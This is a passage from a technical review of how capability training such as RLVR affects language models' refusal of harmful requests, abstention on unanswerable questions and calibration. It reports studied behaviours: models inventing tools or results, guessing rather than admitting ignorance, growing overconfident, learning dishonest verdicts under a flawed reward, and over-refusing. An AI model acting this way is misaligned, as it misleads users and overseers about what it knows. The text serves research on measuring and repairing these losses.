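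Most of this evidence is therefore about recognising harm, an ability that may well survive because the model needs it to understand text. A diagnosis should test the two signals separately, using a harmfulness probe at the end of the instruction and a refusal probe just before the reply, both taken from the original model. If only the harmfulness probe still works, the model can recognise a harmful request but no longer forms the signal to decline it. Refusal in the narrow sense would then be erased, though a few examples might be enough to rebuild it. If both probes still work and the model complies anyway, refusal has been overridden, and patching single components can show where the refusal signal loses its influence.

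## Measuring whether honesty about the limits of knowledge has been lost

Researchers usually test honesty by giving the original and tuned models a set of answerable questions and a set of unanswerable ones, then counting how often each model declines to answer. Declining includes saying "I don't know", asking for a missing detail and objecting to a false premise.

### Two refusal rates

The answerable and unanswerable sets should differ only in whether an answer exists, because a model could otherwise tell them apart by subject or style. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) made matched sets from mathematics and science benchmarks by copying each problem and deleting everything before its final question. A question such as "How much change does she get?" then has no answer, and the missing information is easy to notice. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention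 on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) used subtler problems, each missing only one quantity.

Some test questions meant to be unanswerable still have answers. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, had language models rewrite competition problems to make them unanswerable, and two of the researchers checked 300 samples by hand. About 87% of o3-mini's rewrites were sound, compared with 67% of GPT-4o's, many of which were still answerable or obviously broken. If nobody checks the questions, a model that correctly solves one that is still answerable would be counted as dishonest.

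Let u be the refusal rate on unanswerable questions and a the rate on answerable ones. The refusal difference is u − a. It is zero for a model that declines everything and also for one that answers everything, although the first has a perfect u and the second a perfect a. Many studies report an F1 score instead, which combines the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines with the share of its refusals that are justified. With equal numbers of both kinds of question,

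F1 = 2u / (1 + u + a).

A model that declines everything scores 67% on this measure, which looks respectable.

The refusal difference can also fall without any loss of self-knowledge. Suppose a model declines whenever an internal doubt score passes a cutoff, and the scores for unanswerable and answerable questions follow bell curves whose centres are 1.5 standard deviations apart. With the cutoff halfway between the centres, the model declines 77% of unanswerable questions and 23% of answerable ones, a difference of about 55 points. If training raises the cutoff by 1.5 standard deviations, the rates drop to 23% and 1%, and the difference to about 21 points, even though the doubt score still separates the questions as well as before. Researchers should therefore report both rates, and they need evidence from inside the model to tell whether it lost self-knowledge or only became less willing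 to decline.

### Fine-tuning on HotpotQA

Shi and colleagues measured the honesty of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on FalseQA, a benchmark built around questions with false premises. The model's honesty fell during training on HotpotQA, then rebounded within 60 updates on honesty data.

Shi and colleagues took logistic regression probes that separated answerable from unanswerable FalseQA questions in the original model and applied them to the tuned model. The probes kept a high AUC whether the HotpotQA training had used LoRA or updated all the weights. Shi and colleagues concluded that the tuned model had lost only the expression of its self-knowledge. If so, changing the weights that govern expression should restore honesty without retraining the model.

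### Restoring neurons

Their repair method, Honesty-Critical Neurons Restoration, begins by estimating how much each neuron matters to honesty and to the new task. For each neuron, Shi and colleagues average the squared gradient of the loss with respect to its weights, once over 128 honesty examples and once over 128 task examples. These averages, s_hon and s_task, estimate the diagonal of the Fisher information, so a high value marks a neuron whose weights strongly affect the answers. The neuron's priority is

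r = s_hon × log(s_hon / s_task).

A neuron with s_hon = 4 and s_task = 1 has a priority of 5.5. A neuron that scores 4 on both has a priority of zero, because changing it could harm performance on the task. The method keeps the top half of the neurons in each weight matrix as candidates.

Shi and colleagues next find the matrices in which training changed the candidates most. For each matrix, they divide the norm of the change in the candidates' weights by the norm of their original weights, then select the 40% of matrices with the largest ratios. They then restore the candidates in those matrices, about 20% of the model's parameters, to their values from before the HotpotQA training. The other neurons keep their new values.

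This leaves old neurons working alongside new ones, and a layer that mixes the two no longer produces the outputs it produced in the original model. The last step adjusts the restored neurons to offset the mismatch. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the squared gap between the repaired and original layer outputs, measured on the honesty examples. If training moved weight k by δ, and that weight keeps its new value, the correction is

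c = δ × (column k of H⁻¹) / (entry k,k of H⁻¹).

This is the change in the other weights that best compensates for changing weight k by δ. The method sums these corrections over the unrestored neurons and adds the total to the restored ones. The repair took about four minutes, compared with almost nine for retraining on 5,000 "I don't know" examples.

The average refusal difference over five honesty benchmarks rose from 31.1 to 42.6 points, while accuracy on HotpotQA fell only from 30.65% to 30.30%. In a second model, fine-tuned on medical questions, the difference rose from 34.6 to 46.2 points.

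Shi and colleagues report that the method recovers 33.25% of the lost honesty. They do not define this figure in the main text, and their main results table omits the original model, so the share recovered cannot be calculated from it. Across the two tuned models, the average F1 score rose from 54.6% to 72.9%, a relative gain of about a third. The 33.25% may therefore be the improvement over the tuned model rather than the share of lost honesty recovered.

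The results on FalseQA are less encouraging than the averages. The table gives percentages for the model trained on HotpotQA. The last two columns are calculated from the published F1 score and refusal difference, assuming FalseQA contains equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.

| Treatment | F1 | Refusal difference (points) | Implied refusals, unanswerable | Implied refusals, answerable |
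|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 | 23.3 | 50 | 26 |
| "I don't know" examples mixed into the HotpotQA training | 67.1 | 2.3 | 99 | 97 |
| Neuron restoration | 68.3 | 17.6 | 89 | 71 |

Mixing in "I don't know" examples produced a model that declined almost everything, yet its F1 score rose by more than ten points. Neuron restoration also raised F1 while the refusal difference shrank. In the bell-curve model, the implied rates put the centres about 0.6 standard deviations apart both before and after restoration. On this benchmark, restoration therefore seems to have made the model more likely to decline without making it better at choosing when. Restoration worked much better on questions about concepts that don't exist, where the refusal difference rose from 13.8 to 35.8 points.

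It is also unclear how much the choice of neurons matters. When Shi and colleagues restored randomly chosen neurons but kept the correction step, they still got about half of the gain in the average refusal difference for both models. Restoring random neurons without the correction lowered the difference in the HotpotQA model to 23.0 points, below its level before the repair. The correction therefore accounts for much of the benefit, and the evidence for a distinct group of honesty neurons is only moderate.

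### What a decodable signal proves

A probe can detect information that doesn't affect whether the model declines to answer. For example, questions with false premises often combine words in unusual ways, so a probe could identify them from the wording alone, even in a model that never responds that it doesn't know.

A simple check is whether a result holds when the questions are reworded. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) trained pairs of models on correct or deliberately incorrect answers and found directions that separated their activations almost perfectly, but the separation fell to near chance on paraphrases of the same questions. Pushing activations along these directions measurably changed the models' behaviour only at strengths that also made the text less fluent, so the experiment gave no reliable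 evidence that the directions had a causal role.

Zolfaghari also found that LoRA training leaves a trace that a probe can detect from the first layer on, with an AUC of at least about 0.99, whatever the training data. Researchers who use a probe to compare two models may therefore mistake this trace for a change in honesty. Shi and colleagues largely avoid the problem because their probes compare questions within one model.

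In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model to judge whether a conclusion followed from given facts and rules. The model received a reward for the verdict "derivable" even without a valid proof, but for "underivable" only with a valid certificate. In ten runs, the model ended up giving the honest verdict on at most a fifth of the underivable cases.

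A probe fitted before that training still ranked the cases well, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99. But at its original cutoff, it classified 55% to 98% of the underivable cases as derivable, the same mistake the model made. Training had shifted the underivable cases along the probe's direction but left them distinguishable from the derivable ones. AUC depends only on ranking, so such a shift barely changes it and could have gone unnoticed in the HotpotQA model.

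Researchers could detect a shift by reporting both AUC and accuracy at the old cutoff. To test whether the shift causes the dishonesty, they could subtract it from the tuned model's activations while the model answers. If the model then declines more unanswerable questions but few additional answerable ones, and moving the activations equally far in a random direction doesn't have the same effect, the signal was probably intact but overridden.

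When models write out their reasoning before answering, the text offers further evidence. *AbstentionBench* includes cases in which the reasoning expresses doubt but the final answer is definite. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify the missing information, but kept reasoning long after that. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that reasoning models recognise unsolvable problems internally but fail to abstain. However, some of the written doubt may be habit. One of the models Kirichenko and colleagues tested, s1.1, had learned to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. Counting doubts in the reasoning as abstentions produced more false alarms, particularly for models of this kind.

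### Reasoning training and invented tools

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) extended the test to tools, which are external functions that a model can call, for example to look up the weather. They prepared queries for 296 tools and made sure that each query was impossible to answer without its tool. In one task the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The honest reply in both is that the necessary tool is missing.

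Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that generates several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. As the model's math accuracy rose, it made up tools or tool results more often in both tasks, although the training data contained no tools.

They then trained the same original model to use tools, once with written reasoning before each call and once without. The table shows the percentage of replies that a judge marked as invented and the average reward on held-out tool problems.

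| Version of the model | No tools | Irrelevant tool | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |

Both runs used the same data and reward function, so Yin and colleagues associate the increase with reasoning rather than with reinforcement learning in general. But the model also gained different amounts of skill in the two runs, and the increase might depend on that. Skill gain is probably not the whole explanation, because when the model had no tools, inventions rose about twice as much per unit of reward with reasoning as without it. A run without reasoning that reached the same reward would be a fairer comparison.

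General damage is an unlikely cause of the increase. Training with reasoning lowered the score on one test of instruction-following from 62.4% to 59.8% and raised the score on a separate test of tool use from 13.6% to 23.5%. Competition between skill and disposition would produce this pattern, with a better skill, a weaker disposition and nearly stable unrelated abilities. But every query in the invented-tools test calls for the model to decline, so the test measures only u. A model that had only become more likely to call tools would also do worse on it. Matched queries with the right tool available would show how much of the increase comes from this general tendency to call tools.

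The models' internal activations do not yet explain the increase. Yin and colleagues compared activations before and after the GSM8K training using centred kernel alignment, a similarity measure that equals 1 when two models represent a set of inputs in the same way. Similarity stayed above 0.9 for mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 for tool queries in early and middle layers. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) presents this drop as the mechanism, but Yin and colleagues say they have no complete causal account. In the model trained to use tools, which invented far more than the original, similarity fell only to about 0.86 on tool problems and almost as far on mathematics. A classifier trained on the most informative activations from Yin and colleagues' study separated correct from invented replies with only slightly over 64% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

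### Do other reasoning models show the same loss?

Yin and colleagues also compared eight pairs of models or settings. The reasoning version invented more tools in every pair, but the gaps varied widely. With no tools available, the ordinary Qwen3-4B invented tools in 3.4% of replies and its reasoning version did so in 29.4%. For Qwen3-8B, the rate was 4.1% with reasoning off and 5.4% with it on, a difference of about four replies out of 296 that could easily be chance.

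Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were trained from and found that abstention fell by an average of 24%. It fell even on mathematics and science questions, where the reasoning training had improved accuracy. The judge that scored the answers agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences on single datasets mean little.

Tsvilodub and colleagues compared models from six families and found that the gap between accuracy on answerable questions and correct abstention on unanswerable ones was larger in the reasoning versions. They attribute this to reasoning training, but the gap also widens when a model gets better at answering and abstains as often as before. Developers may also have changed other parts of the training between the two versions.

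Checkpoints from a single training run avoid most of these problems, and the developers of the Tülu 3 models released one after each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning and preference training improved abstention on most kinds of unanswerable question, though not on those with missing context. The final stage, RLVR on mathematics and instruction-following, then reduced abstention. They found consistent results with the 70-billion-parameter version.

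Shi, Zhao and Song measured the change directly by training four models on about 40,000 competition problems. They told each model to write "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. On unanswerable word problems, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%, and the other three models ended at 1% or below. Only that exact phrase in the answer box counted as a refusal, even if a model explained in other words what was missing. Part of the drop could therefore be a change in wording.

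### What the reward pays for

Ordinary rewards for correct answers discourage a model from admitting ignorance. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Ravikumar points out that popular benchmarks have the same flaw, since random guessing scores 25% on four-option questions and declining to answer scores zero.

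Training on mathematics data gives a model no direct reason to stop refusing harmful requests, because the data contain none. But it does reward the model for always producing an answer, and a model that applied this habit to unanswerable questions would seem less honest. The habit could spread even if honesty and mathematical skill shared no scarce resources inside the model.

Changing the training data is one way to test the incentive explanation. Shi, Zhao and Song replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then refused 85% of unanswerable word problems, compared with 8% without this change. Its accuracy was 85% instead of 90% on GSM8K and stayed at 72% on a harder mathematics test. If honesty and skill were competing for very limited capacity in the model, accuracy would probably have fallen further. But incentives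 can't explain everything, because the two tool-training runs used the same reward function and differed greatly in how often the model invented tools.

The repaired model may also refuse too many questions. It refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions, a type absent from its training, but Shi, Zhao and Song did not report how many answerable factual questions it refused. Its accuracy on solvable mathematics problems doesn't rule out over-refusal, because the model could be refusing factual questions whether or not they are answerable.

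Rewards for declining to answer need limits for the same reason. Let b be the reward for "I don't know", r the reward for a correct answer and p the model's success rate. Answering earns a higher average reward when pr > b. Bottman and Oblomkov tested versions of this rule in seven settings, including school mathematics, and no run with pr/b above 1 collapsed. In the mathematics setting, collapse means the model says "I don't know" to problems it could often solve.

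Other studies set rewards differently. *Abstain-R1* (2026) deducts a point when the model declines a solvable problem. On an unanswerable problem, it gives 0.3 points for declining and a full point only if the model also identifies what is missing. According to *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for abstaining can cut wrong answers substantially without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

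### Guessing by frontier models

Frontier models with similar skill can differ widely in how readily they guess. *CausalDS* (2026) tested twelve models on causal questions about data, some of which call for abstention. In one group of questions on its realistic exam, ten of the twelve models scored 100% on content, but pass rates for abstention ranged from 20.5% to 100%. Only GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on abstention in this group on both the realistic exam and a harder one.

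This uncontrolled comparison can't show whether training in a skill made any of the models guess more, because they differ in size, training data and much else. It does show that a highly skilled model can abstain at least some of the time when it should. Rates also vary within a single model. On the realistic exam, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 86.7% of the abstention items about whether the data could identify a causal effect, but only 11.1% of those about estimating an effect or diagnosing bias.

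The amount of reasoning a model does when answering can also affect how often it abstains. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) compared reasoning settings of GPT 5.4 on robot tasks that the model should have declined, and found that higher settings reduced abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's reasoning limit in steps from 512 tokens to 4,096. Its accuracy improved, while abstention stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and worsened on another. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. A test of whether training reduced honesty therefore has to give the original and trained models the same reasoning budget. Otherwise, researchers may attribute to training a change caused by the budget.

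## Measuring whether calibration has been lost

After training, a model can answer more questions correctly and still make it harder for users to tell which answers to trust. Testing for this requires only a confidence figure and a right-or-wrong label for each answer, but developers rarely publish the result. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the technical reports of nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that none gave calibration figures. Anyone who wants to know whether further training harmed calibration therefore has to measure both the original model and the trained one.

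### Choosing a confidence signal and a score

Researchers can estimate a model's confidence from the probabilities of the tokens in its answer, ask the model to state a percentage, or sample several answers to the same question and count how many agree. If seven of ten samples agree, the confidence in that answer is 70%. Researchers who use token probabilities have to choose between the probability of the whole answer and the average per token, which can differ widely for long answers. If an answer has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, the whole answer has a probability of only 37%, but the average per token is 99%.

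A model can be well calibrated by one of these signals and badly by another, so a before-and-after comparison has to use the same signal and the same prompt. Stated confidence matters most to users, who see only the text, but a model doesn't always give it. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 72% of Qwen3-14B's responses to questions from the NQ-open set contained a usable confidence figure. If training changes that share, the calibration scores from before and after training will cover different sets of answers.

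If n_m of the N answers fall into confidence group m, then

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 70% confidence before training and 55 are right. All the answers fall into one group, so the ECE is the gap between 70% and 55%, or 0.15. After training, it gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 60 are right, so the ECE is 0.30. Accuracy has risen by five points, but the calibration error has doubled.

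The Brier score is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence in an answer and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. When every answer has the same confidence c and the accuracy is a, the score equals (c − a)² + a(1 − a). In the example, it rises from 0.27 to 0.33.

ECE depends on how researchers group the answers, and a model can have an ECE of 0 even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the trained model in the example attached 60% to every answer, its ECE would be 0, but those confidences wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Its Brier score would still be 0.24. Its AUC, here the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, would be 0.5, the same as guessing. But AUC can stay the same when calibration gets worse, because a uniform shift in confidence doesn't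 change it, as with the honesty probes.

ECE can also fall while a model becomes more confident. If average confidence rises from 93% to 100% and accuracy rises from 40% to 63%, the gap between them shrinks from 53 points to 37. A useful report therefore gives average confidence and accuracy separately, alongside ECE, the Brier score and AUC.

### Rewards with and without confidence

With RLVR's usual reward of 1 or 0, the average reward in the worked example rises from 0.55 to 0.60, with no penalty for the extra 20 points of confidence. The reward doesn't depend on any confidence figure the model states, so nothing in training pushes that figure down when the answer is wrong.

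Training changes token probabilities more directly, because the average reward on a question is the total probability the model gives to correct responses, and training raises that total towards 1. The extra confidence is justified on questions the model has learned to solve, but it can carry over to questions the model still gets wrong.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that overconfidence is built into this kind of training. Their first proposition is that, unless the objective also rewards variety, any optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct response. This is too strong, because if a question has two correct responses, any division of the probability between them, including all of it on one, earns the full reward.

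Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a remedy called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes a confidence figure q after its answer and receives

y − (q − y)².

If a model states confidence q in an answer that has probability p of being right, its average reward is p² − (q − p)². For a given p, this is highest when q = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The reward is then p², which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right. In the worked example, training raises accuracy but worsens calibration, and the average reward falls from 0.28 to 0.27. The trained model would earn 0.36 if it stated 60% confidence.

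Not every measure of calibration works in this role. With the logarithmic score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated at 50% confidence, earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer that is certainly wrong, stated at 0%, earns 0, so a model could gain by answering wrongly on purpose. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) relates the RLCR reward to the decision to accept or reject an answer. Suppose someone accepts an answer only when its confidence reaches a threshold t, gaining 1 − t if it is right and losing t if it is wrong. The RLCR reward is exactly twice that person's average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

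### Does calibration conflict with accuracy?

In theory, RLCR should not reduce accuracy, but Ma and colleagues argue that it does in practice, because the updates that improve accuracy and calibration point in opposing directions. They assume that the model is overconfident, meaning its average confidence on a question exceeds its accuracy, and that correct responses tend to carry higher confidence. Training could then lower average confidence by making high-confidence responses rarer, but this would tend to lower accuracy too, because those responses are the most likely to be right.

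They express this as an inner product of the two gradients, using Fisher information to measure distance. A negative value means that a step towards one goal is a step away from the other. For a calibration loss ℓ, they obtain

−(∂ℓ/∂c) × Cov(R, φ).

The loss of an overconfident model grows with c, and they assume the covariance is positive, so the product is negative.

The derivation treats accuracy as fixed while confidence changes, although both depend on the same weights. If the loss is (c − a)² and both are allowed to vary, the inner product becomes

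2(c − a) × (Var(R) − Cov(R, φ)).

Because φ lies between 0 and 1, the covariance can't exceed the variance, and the product is never negative for an overconfident model. Such a model can close its gap by getting more answers right. The conflict appears only when the method treats accuracy as a fixed target. Even then, a model that states its confidence as a number can change that number without changing its answer.

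DCPO, the method Ma and colleagues propose, relies on that freedom. It applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and a separate calibration reward only to the confidence tokens. In their ablation, training without this separation lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 60.8% to 57.3% and raised ECE from 0.128 to 0.258. This is good evidence that how the rewards are combined matters, but it is not good evidence that skill and calibration are incompatible.

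A second argument concerns whether a model ranks correct responses above wrong ones. In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) compare pairs of responses to the same question, one correct and one wrong. Let t be the correct response's average log-probability per token minus the wrong one's. They show that, for small updates, a common version of GRPO raises the average t. AUC is the share of pairs in which t is positive, so it doesn't necessarily rise with the average.

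The average gap can rise while AUC falls. Suppose two pairs each have a gap of 0.1, so both are ranked correctly. If training changes the gaps to 3 and −1, their average rises from 0.1 to 1, but AUC falls from 100% to 50%. Wang, Lou and colleagues replace the average with a logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−t/τ)), which falls only slightly when an already large gap widens. With τ = 1, the total loss in this example rises from 1.29 to 1.36, so minimising this loss would not favour the change.

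The theorem means that GRPO isn't guaranteed to improve AUC, not that AUC must fall. AUC did fall in the paper's experiments, which trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on 20,000 mathematics problems. With the logistic loss and a filter for misleading samples, the 7-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.79 on the 2025 AIME competition, compared with 0.54 under GRPO, and accuracy was similar or better. Adding only the filter to GRPO did not improve AUC. All the tests were in mathematics, and AUC doesn't measure overconfidence.

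### What happened to stated confidence after RLVR

Three studies compared an original model with versions trained by RLVR and RLCR, and asked each model to state its confidence. They are the study by Damani and colleagues, *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026), and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026). Each cell in the table gives results for the original, RLVR and RLCR models, in that order. Accuracy is in per cent.

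| Study, model and training data | Accuracy, trained domain | ECE, trained domain | Accuracy, other domains | ECE, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani, Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 39.7 / 63.0 / 62.1 | 0.53 / 0.37 / 0.03 | 53.3 / 53.9 / 56.2 | 0.40 / 0.46 / 0.21 |
| Damani, Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.1 / 72.9 / 72.7 | 0.39 / 0.26 / 0.10 | 47.8 / 52.5 / 50.9 | 0.45 / 0.49 / 0.25 |
| Lee, Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 41.2 / 56.9 / 54.8 | 0.54 / 0.40 / 0.22 | 43.5 / 47.6 / 46.0 | 0.49 / 0.50 / 0.20 |
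| Lee, Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 55.6 / 66.6 / 66.0 | 0.42 / 0.32 / 0.16 | 51.4 / 47.2 / 51.0 | 0.34 / 0.48 / 0.22 |
| Lee, distilled Llama-8B, mathematics | 33.2 / 59.5 / 52.1 | 0.63 / 0.35 / 0.29 | 46.0 / 40.5 / 42.1 | 0.44 / 0.53 / 0.28 |
| Wang and Luo, Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 59.3 / 64.2 / 65.3 | 0.34 / 0.32 / 0.14 | 45.4 / 43.9 / 44.0 | 0.47 / 0.52 / 0.31 |

In all six comparisons, RLVR lowered ECE in the trained domain and raised it elsewhere, so a test on the trained skill alone would have shown calibration improving. Average confidence explains the pattern. When a model is overconfident at every level, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so adding ECE to accuracy gives average confidence. For the HotpotQA model, this is about 93% before RLVR and 100% afterwards, both on HotpotQA and on other questions. Accuracy on HotpotQA rose by 23 points, more than the roughly 7-point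 rise in confidence, so ECE fell. On other questions, accuracy rose by less than one point, so ECE increased.

ECE outside the trained domain rose in every row, by amounts ranging from 0.01 to 0.14. In the last three rows, part of the rise came from lower accuracy rather than higher confidence. The original models were already poorly calibrated, with an ECE of at least 0.34 in every case. The Qwen2.5-7B rows start from a pretrained model that had not yet been aligned, so the other rows are closer to narrow capability training.

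Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) report a clearer loss of calibration in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics and tested it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Accuracy rose from 52.3% to 56.9%, but ECE also rose, from 0.218 to 0.272. Training with their modified reward, RLCM, raised accuracy to 57.6% and left ECE almost unchanged at 0.219.

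RLCM interrupts the model's reasoning at several points and has it answer four times from each. The share of correct answers measures how promising the reasoning was at that point, and a probe estimates the model's confidence there from its activations. RLCM adds a small bonus to the reward for a correct final answer, based on how much higher the probe's average confidence is at promising points than at unpromising ones. The bonus rewards higher confidence where success is more likely, without requiring the confidence to match an exact probability.

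In the study's main model, however, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, GRPO improved calibration on GPQA-Diamond, lowering ECE from 0.177 to 0.110. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model's average ECE rose from 0.101 to 0.130, but the part due to overconfidence barely changed, from 0.066 to 0.065. The increase came from underconfidence, whereas the usual complaint about RLVR is that it makes models overconfident.

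These figures also depend on the probes. Wang, Zuo and colleagues trained separate probes for the original and GRPO models after reinforcement learning, using responses to 80 mathematics problems, whereas the RLCM probe was trained throughout reinforcement learning. A higher ECE on science questions could mean that the GRPO model's confidence became less reliable, or only that its probe transferred less well from mathematics. Asking the same models to state their confidence would help distinguish these explanations.

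Ma and colleagues found similarly mixed results in Qwen3-8B. Across five mathematics benchmarks, GRPO lowered the ECE of stated confidence from 0.435 to 0.372 and that of token probabilities from 0.311 to 0.248. They argue that overconfidence still grew, because positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only groups where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probabilities, though it fell for stated confidence. But PCE omits terms from the ECE sum, so it can't exceed ECE when both use the same groups, and the reported 0.362 is well above 0.248. The rise in average confidence during training, from about 0.88 to above 0.98, is firmer evidence that the model became more certain.

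### What calibration rewards cost

RLCR lowered ECE in all six comparisons in the table, both in the trained domain and elsewhere. Its accuracy in the trained domain was within about a point of RLVR's in four comparisons, two points lower in a fifth, and 7.4 points lower in the sixth, which used the distilled Llama model.

Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from extra reasoning about uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues prompted their HotpotQA-trained RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip that analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below the RLVR model's. Part of the RLCR model's advantage could come from practice, since the RLVR model never had to state its confidence during training.

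Later studies disagree about whether RLCR lowers accuracy. Ma and colleagues report that it cut accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 40.0% to 32.8%, but the competition has only 30 problems, so the drop is about two problems. Across five benchmarks, accuracy was 56.5% with RLCR and 57.4% with GRPO when both models also had to state their confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues retested the methods on Qwen3-8B and found that RLCR did not lower accuracy in the trained domain, where it reached 65.3%, compared with 64.7% for DCPO and 64.2% for RLVR. DCPO had a slightly lower ECE than RLCR there and a slightly higher one elsewhere, and its large advantage in accuracy did not reappear.

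RLCR's worst result comes from the distilled Qwen model that Wang, Zuo and colleagues trained. After RLCR, the model's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was 37.6%, compared with 44.8% for the original model and 47.6% after GRPO, and the ECE of its stated confidence was 0.562. When they varied the weight of the Brier term, accuracy and calibration traded off, and no setting consistently improved both. RLCM showed no such trade-off when they varied its weight tenfold.

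Wang, Luo and colleagues offer a reason why calibration rewards can fall short. Reinforcement learning improves a model only through the responses it happens to produce, and three models they examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. If a model states value i with probability π_i, the gradient on that value's score is

π_i × (u_i − J),

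where u_i is the average calibration reward for stating i and J is the average over all values. A figure that the model states once in a thousand responses receives almost no update, even if it would be the right one. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics set than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. For each question, they sample 50 responses and give each a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the response's correctness, scored as 100% or 0%. If the model solves a question 30% of the time, a correct response gets a target of 65% and a wrong one 15%. The model then learns confidence from all the responses but reasoning only from the correct ones. RLCR training from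 this starting point raised accuracy from 65.3% to 67.2% and lowered ECE from 0.14 to 0.09 in the trained domain. Outside that domain, accuracy rose from 44.0% to 45.7% and ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.18.

### Competition or a consequence of the objective?

In most of these experiments, restoring calibration reduced accuracy little or not at all, and CalibSFT improved both. Accuracy should have fallen if skill and calibration competed for limited capacity in the model, so learning the skill didn't require losing calibration. The simplest explanation for the loss is that the training objective doesn't penalize errors in confidence. This doesn't explain weaker refusal, because the mathematics data contain no harmful requests.

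The main counterevidence comes from the distilled Llama model. RL-ARC, which also scores the model's confidence in its reasoning, narrowed the accuracy gap with RLVR from 7.4 points to 2.8 and lowered ECE further. So the reward design accounts for at least part of the lost accuracy, and competition for the model's limited capacity could account for the rest. Repeating the comparison with smaller and larger models from one family would test this, since limited capacity should matter less as models grow.

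A reward that ignores stated confidence gives a model no reason to raise or lower it, so the objective alone doesn't explain why average stated confidence rose in most of the comparisons in the table. Changes in the model's reasoning might be responsible. Wang, Zuo and colleagues found that GRPO markedly reduced phrases of self-correction in the distilled Qwen model's reasoning on AIME problems, while RLCM largely preserved them. A model that writes fewer such phrases may then state higher confidence. Researchers could check by giving the original and trained models the same written solution and asking each how likely the solution is to be right. If the trained model is no more confident than the original, the change lies in the reasoning it writes for itself.

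### Signals inside the model

There is little direct evidence about what causes calibration loss inside the model. The best-known candidates are entropy neurons, also called confidence neurons, in the last MLP layer. They add large vectors to the residual stream but hardly change which token scores highest. The larger the vector, the more the final normalisation shrinks everything else in the stream, which changes how evenly probability is spread across tokens.

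*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) looked for entropy neurons before and after post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Each time, the researchers took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weight norms and picked the ten whose effect varied least across token scores. The neurons picked before and after overlapped heavily and had similar properties, so the researchers concluded that entropy neurons can't explain the change in confidence. But they based that conclusion on the neurons' weights, and the same neurons could still be more or less active after post-training because earlier layers feed them different input.

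*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) provides weak evidence that fine-tuning can affect confidence neurons. In its experiments on GPT-2 models, replacing the activations of the top three confidence neurons with their averages harmed predictions less after ordinary fine-tuning than before it. This suggests that the neurons had lost some influence. But GPT-2 is an old, small model, and the fine-tuning was a control for removing normalisation rather than training in a skill.

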